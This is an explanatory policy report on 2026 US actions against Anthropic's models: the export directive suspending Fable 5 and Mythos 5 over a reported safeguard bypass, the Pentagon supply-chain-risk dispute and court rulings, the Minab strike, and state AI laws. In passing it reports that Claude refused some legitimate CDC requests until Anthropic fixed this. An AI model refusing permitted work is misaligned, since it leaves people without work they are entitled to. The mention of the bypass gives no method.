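The export directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 came ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models. Export control laws require a government licence before sensitive goods, software or technology reach foreigners, and American officials had previously applied them to AI mainly by restricting chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of these laws to regulate a particular frontier model.

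### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

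Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy first raised the matter on a call about something else and said he was worried about every leading developer's models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little to gain from a shutdown. At least five other companies called officials.

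On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., warning of criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to block everyone to be sure of excluding foreign nationals. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models stayed available.

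Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, reports Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. But he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed, writes Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

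### The disputed danger

The government feared that hostile foreigners could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem.

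Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Consistent with this, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks.

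Anthropic replied that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and argued that recalling a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

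Anthropic's later tests support its side. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, the shutdown did not keep this exploit from China, because a Chinese model could already produce it. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but outsiders could repeat the tests. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. The government's evidence is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, officials described it only orally.

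To get its product back, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### How a law on exports reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Lutnick relied on a clause that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

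The directive applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer in San Francisco reads the source code of a controlled program, the law treats the code as exported to France.

It is much less clear that using a model counts as receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which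 suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to Britons and Canadians too.

The government has two possible responses. The first is to point to distillation, in which a rival collects enough of a model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese laboratories doing this, and if it can be done, access to a model is arguably a form of release. But the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

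The other answer is that some of a model's replies are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible for this kind of reason, but says a ban on all foreign use would still depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which is the fact in dispute. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected only its foreign staff. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

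No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. The next developer to receive a similar directive will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

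### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, fewer than the 30 that the June order allows for testing. But this directive took away a product that some customers had already built into their own software, whereas a review before release delays one they do not yet have. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to a restricted model. Companies still have reason to do this work after the shutdown, as long as Lutnick can bring the controls back.

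America's allies were alarmed because they had lost access along with its adversaries. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected their reactions. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can shut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain.

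European governments kept working with Washington. In late June the EU and several of them joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, while the EU was still trying to get access to Mythos. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said foreign governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative, but the European statements suggest the same attitude.

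The directive also undercut Trump's own programme for selling American AI abroad, which offers approved companies faster export licences and government credit. Applications closed on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme evidently no longer mattered to those in charge. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought the shutdown might be a one-off, but expected exporters to prepare for suddenly losing a component. A White House spokesman defended it as an attempt to balance innovation and security.

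Foreign buyers now have a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model available, because a model they have already downloaded cannot be recalled. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in the Chinese developer Z.AI rose by more than 30% after the shutdown. By mid-July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

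The directive probably explains only a small part of that ranking, since Chinese models were already spreading fast in 2025. Its effect may be easier to see in contracts than in market share, because a customer can keep paying Anthropic while holding a free Chinese model as a backup. The backup gives the customer some leverage over Anthropic's prices.

The order could gain only a little time to offset these drawbacks. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) summarises an article by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-weight ones less than a year behind.

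### Comparison with a licensing law

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, so the directive can only be compared with what such a law would normally contain. A letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is a good guide to what the directive lacked. Its 12 questions include what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide. A competent licensing law would settle most of these points before any dispute arose.

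| | June export directive | A licensing law with the usual protections |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A 90-minute demand, then a letter with immediate effect | The developer applies before release and knows the timetable |
| Evidence | An oral account and a letter without technical findings | Set tests and written reasons |
| Appeal | Talks with the department, or a lawsuit on uncertain law | A route to a tribunal or court |
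| Predictability | No published threshold, and controls that can return | The same criteria for every developer covered |
| Speed | Models offline the same day, Fable 5 back after 18 days | Weeks or months for each model, unless the law sets a deadline |

Few people inside the government had to agree to the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

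The directive was faster than a licensing law would be, and it directly stopped only one company. A licensing law would make every covered developer wait, and China's experience shows that the wait can last months while a regulator learns its job. A badly run licensing system could easily delay American developers more in total than this directive did.

The export order also affected companies other than Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in the June order.

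### A necessary backstop, or the price of having no rules

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues for the directive on the grounds that it is more cautious to stop the export first and debate the technical merits later. Congress cannot write a rule in time for a danger that officials have only just discovered. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on open-weight models, but it applies less to Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could control. Anthropic disabled the model in less than five hours. Kessler also rejected the idea that more regulation "equates to more national security".

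Critics answer that the government needed such a blunt measure because it had refused to create a better one. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives. Export law regulates who may receive a technology, so officials could not use it to directly order a fix by a certain date while the model stayed available. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a process.

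Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a grudge against Anthropic as a motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year in a dispute over military use, and a judge later found the Pentagon's measures unlawful (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Sacks denied any connection, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Published criteria would have let the government show this.

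The critics have the stronger argument in this case, because most of the avoidable harm came from the lack of warning or criteria and from a nationality test that had little to do with whether the safeguards worked. But they and the directive's defenders disagree less than it seems. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, and a licensing law could include an emergency power with a short time limit and a duty to give reasons. The law would need this power even if the government tested models before release. By Anthropic's account, the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and still changed its mind within three days.

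## Safety limits when the military is the customer

Three months before the June export directive, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, its family of AI models. The Pentagon's supporters say such limits weaken the military. The Pentagon's critics reply that soldiers need reliable systems more than anyone else.

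### The rules the Pentagon sets for itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban them, but it requires that their design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

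Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before development and again before troops receive it. Developers must also test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and test it again after changes. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. Software that only suggests targets does not need this approval, because a person still decides to fire.

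In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that added limits on AI more generally and pushed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models. The framework issued with it forbade removing humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also required rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff for any AI used to estimate civilian casualties before a strike. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system first.

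Biden's AI order had commissioned the memorandum, so the memorandum came under the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing by about half. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The strategy required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so under such a contract the main limit on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

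### The case for fewer limits

Speed is the most obvious military reason to want fewer limits. A force that finds targets quickly can hit a missile launcher before it fires or moves. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. Human staff alone would have struggled to prepare that many targets so quickly. Hegseth's strategy accepts imperfect AI because it treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

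Competition with rival states strengthens the case for drones that can fire without human approval. If an enemy jams the communications link, a drone that needs approval cannot fire, while an autonomous one can keep fighting. American commanders cannot count on China or Russia to give up that advantage.

The argument about democracy is the hardest to answer. Voters can't remove a software company's chief executive as they can a president who misuses the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. An officer facing incoming missiles should not have to call a supplier for permission. Pentagon official Emil Michael gave the court an example of such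 control, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

There is less evidence that such limits have hurt operations. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The version sold to national security agencies had looser terms. The court found that Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude from its government customers, apart from the negotiations over those terms.

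### Reliability as a military advantage

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a new torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested with live warheads, partly to save money. As a result, submarine crews in the Pacific spent almost two years firing torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or hit a ship without exploding. The tests would have cost far less than the Navy lost through these failures. Some captains stopped trusting the magnetic detonator and disabled it against orders.

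AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to see. A language model can state a wrong answer confidently, and an enemy can plant text or images to mislead it. A commander who has seen this happen will either ignore the system or assign people to check everything it produces, which sacrifices the speed that justified buying it. Commanders can learn from testing when to rely on the system.

This argument also has limits. A weapon only has to work better than the alternative, and thorough testing doesn't help if the model arrives after the war is over. Some restrictions also have little to do with reliability, such as a ban on surveillance of Americans, which protects their rights whether or not the software works.

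Even the Pentagon's case against Anthropic was based on fears about reliability. Michael warned of hidden biases and of "drift", in which a model's behaviour changes as the developer adds new data. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those are good reasons to test every supplier's models, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers already do with each new version of Claude before approving it for operational use.

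### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". These bans were contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. While both bans were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

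That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

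Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the national defence. Using the Act implied that the armed forces needed Anthropic, even though the first threat treated it as a danger to them.

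Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. In it, he said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that the company had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and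 Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
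|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and instead cited a lack of trust. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing business with the company, and that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction.

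The appeals court in Washington read the broader law differently. As Bot Mutiny reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one in training, so its good intentions did not remove the risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

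Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception, not at a supplier that openly states its conditions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers too, because every developer shapes its models in training. But both courts left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers, and doing so would have settled who decides on military operations, with no need for a designation. The designation also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their models that the Pentagon needs to know about. In Lin's court, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the government's measures could discourage discussion of such weaknesses.

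### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including where contractors would supply or use it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three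 major cases since 2018.

Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. The ban would settle the matter only if it covered both laws.

The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. By early September it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its technology chief (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan 2026,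 *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so he had little reason to say otherwise. But if he is right, Anthropic's limits never gave it much of a veto, because the Pentagon could replace its models in about seven months.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, which makes it hard to believe that the whole government regarded the company as a likely saboteur. NASA and the NSA began using Mythos around April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The NSA, which has the main role in testing under the June order, is part of the Pentagon. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that officials had pressed for more federal agencies to get Mythos so that the agencies could search their own networks for flaws. Four days after the appeals ruling,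 Amodei signed the September accord with Trump.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude the day before. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called the strike the deadliest reported in the war. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

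The cause is less certain. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. A partisan newsletter relayed the officials' account under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which overstates AI's role, since the officials named it as one of several causes.

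Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, published by The Next Web in June, reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. This is credible because Anthropic cannot see the military's requests. Amodei also said a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made it in this case.

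A person could have approved the target without checking it carefully. The armed forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so they may have spent far longer than that on each target, but the public has no way to find out. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what Maven's recommendation was based on, whether a language model contributed to it, or how long a person spent reviewing it.

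If a person did approve the strike, it was not autonomous warfare, so neither of Anthropic's two bans would have prevented it. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to software that recommends targets either. A more reliable model might have made the same mistake from the same outdated record. Biden's framework came closer to addressing the problem because it required testing and trained staff when AI is used to estimate civilian casualties. Checking recent images of every site would probably have meant fewer strikes on the first day, which is a real military disadvantage. The Pentagon would also have needed enough people to do the checking, and Bloomberg reported that it had been cutting staff.

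## State safety laws and the campaign for one federal rule

California, New York and Illinois have passed the only binding American safety laws for companies that build frontier models. Since 2025 the White House, many Republicans and much of the technology industry have tried to set state AI laws aside, often arguing that America can't stay ahead of China under fifty sets of rules.

### The patchwork argument and the reply

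A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a separate version for Illinois. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for everyone, even though voters elsewhere didn't elect its legislators. States can also change their laws every year, so a company has to watch fifty legislatures while its Chinese competitors answer to one national government. Supporters of federal pre-emption of state laws conclude that one national rule would protect the public while doing less to reduce the US lead over China. Some Democrats agree, including Representative Scott Peters of California, who wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (quoted in Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

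The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Even if the estimate is right, it mostly concerns how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI and doesn't show how far OpenAI is ahead of Moonshot.

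CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count covers AI bills of every kind, and very few of the 131 laws were aimed at developers of frontier models.

Defenders of state laws reply that somebody has to act while Congress does not. As of 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI bills (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Defenders also say that a few similar state laws are no great burden, which can be checked by comparing the laws.

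### The three laws compared

The table draws on a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum and two later summaries, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
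| Who has the fuller duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large developers, also defined partly by revenue |
| Public safety framework, and a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
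| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who doubted the legality of the June export directive, calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical". None of the laws forbids what another requires, so a developer could comply with all three by following the strictest rule in each row. It would write one safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours (or 24 if lives are in danger), file some forms and hire an auditor. Complying would be much more expensive if, for example, one state required developers to publish test results that another wanted kept secret.

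The Illinois audit is the largest added requirement, but the six companies that signed the September accord have already promised to appoint outside auditors by the end of December. None of the laws makes a developer wait for permission to train or release a model. On this evidence, three state laws burden a developer little more than one does, and they barely reduce the US lead in AI.

The industry has a stronger case for worrying about future state laws than about existing ones. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the people who wrote the three laws always meant them as a foundation, and he expects states to pass tougher ones as the risks grow. If one large state required approval before training, developers across the country would have to wait for its officials. That is a good reason for Congress to stop states from licensing models, but a weak reason to remove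 duties to publish and report.

Another argument for federal law is that states may be bad at regulating AI safety. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing as little trouble as possible. He also says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's financial regulator can write some rules but may struggle to supervise software companies on the other side of the country.

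The federal government has far more staff, money and technical knowledge than the states. Building a regulator takes time, so Bullock wants the federal government to start before a crisis. This is a much stronger argument for a federal law than the burden of state rules. It also supports a more demanding law, because a capable regulator can ask harder questions than a state that checks whether a document exists.

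### Attempts to stop the states

In 2025 Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws, putting a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill that offered nothing in place of those laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models or automated decision systems, but not laws that helped the industry. Its leading supporter in the Senate was Ted Cruz, who wanted to outrace China without European-style rules. Late in the talks, negotiators cut the moratorium to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

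The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself must have been among the 99 and some senators were giving up on a measure they expected to fail. Still, the vote showed that Republicans could not be relied on to give up their own states' laws for the race with China, especially when Congress had no federal protection to offer instead.

Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from federal broadband money left over after building networks.

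The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department later intervened in litigation over it. The law was meant to keep AI from treating people unfairly in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other matters. It was an odd target in the competition with China, because a recruitment tool adds very little to American power. Colorado's legislature has since replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer.

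On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". One of the seven priorities in its framework was "Enabling Innovation and Ensuring American AI Dominance", according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. States could keep laws of general application, including fraud and child-protection laws, and could decide where companies may build data centres, but they could not regulate how developers build models. The reason given, as quoted in Biometric Update, was that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

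This argument is stronger than a complaint about paperwork, because foreign policy is a federal responsibility. A state that barred a developer from working with the National Security Agency would plainly interfere with that responsibility. But shipyards and aircraft factories also matter to national security and still have to follow state labour and environmental laws, and a company isn't conducting foreign policy when it publishes its safety framework under California law.

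The industry meanwhile kept fighting state bills one at a time, with little success. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### The Great American AI Act

After the moratorium failed, Jay Obernolte, who had supported it, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a pre-emption bill. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. In June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered developers relief from state laws in exchange for stronger federal ones.

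Large developers would have duties much like those California imposes, and would have to report serious incidents to CAISI, the federal testing office. Within a year, and every six months after that, they would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. CAISI would get $100 million a year and the power to write rules for auditors. Bullock found an enforcement gap, since a developer that let the auditors in might not have to fix the problems they identified.

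The draft would also strengthen America's position abroad. It would direct federal agencies to build alliances with friendly governments on AI research and standards, and CAISI's director would oversee assessments of both American and competitors' systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Obernolte and Trahan argued for their draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking for a framework that "ensures the US leads the world".

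In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still enforce laws on what happens after release. Many laws do not fit neatly into either category. If a state forbids chatbots from talking to children about sex, the law concerns a released product, but to comply, the developer may have to change how it trains the model.

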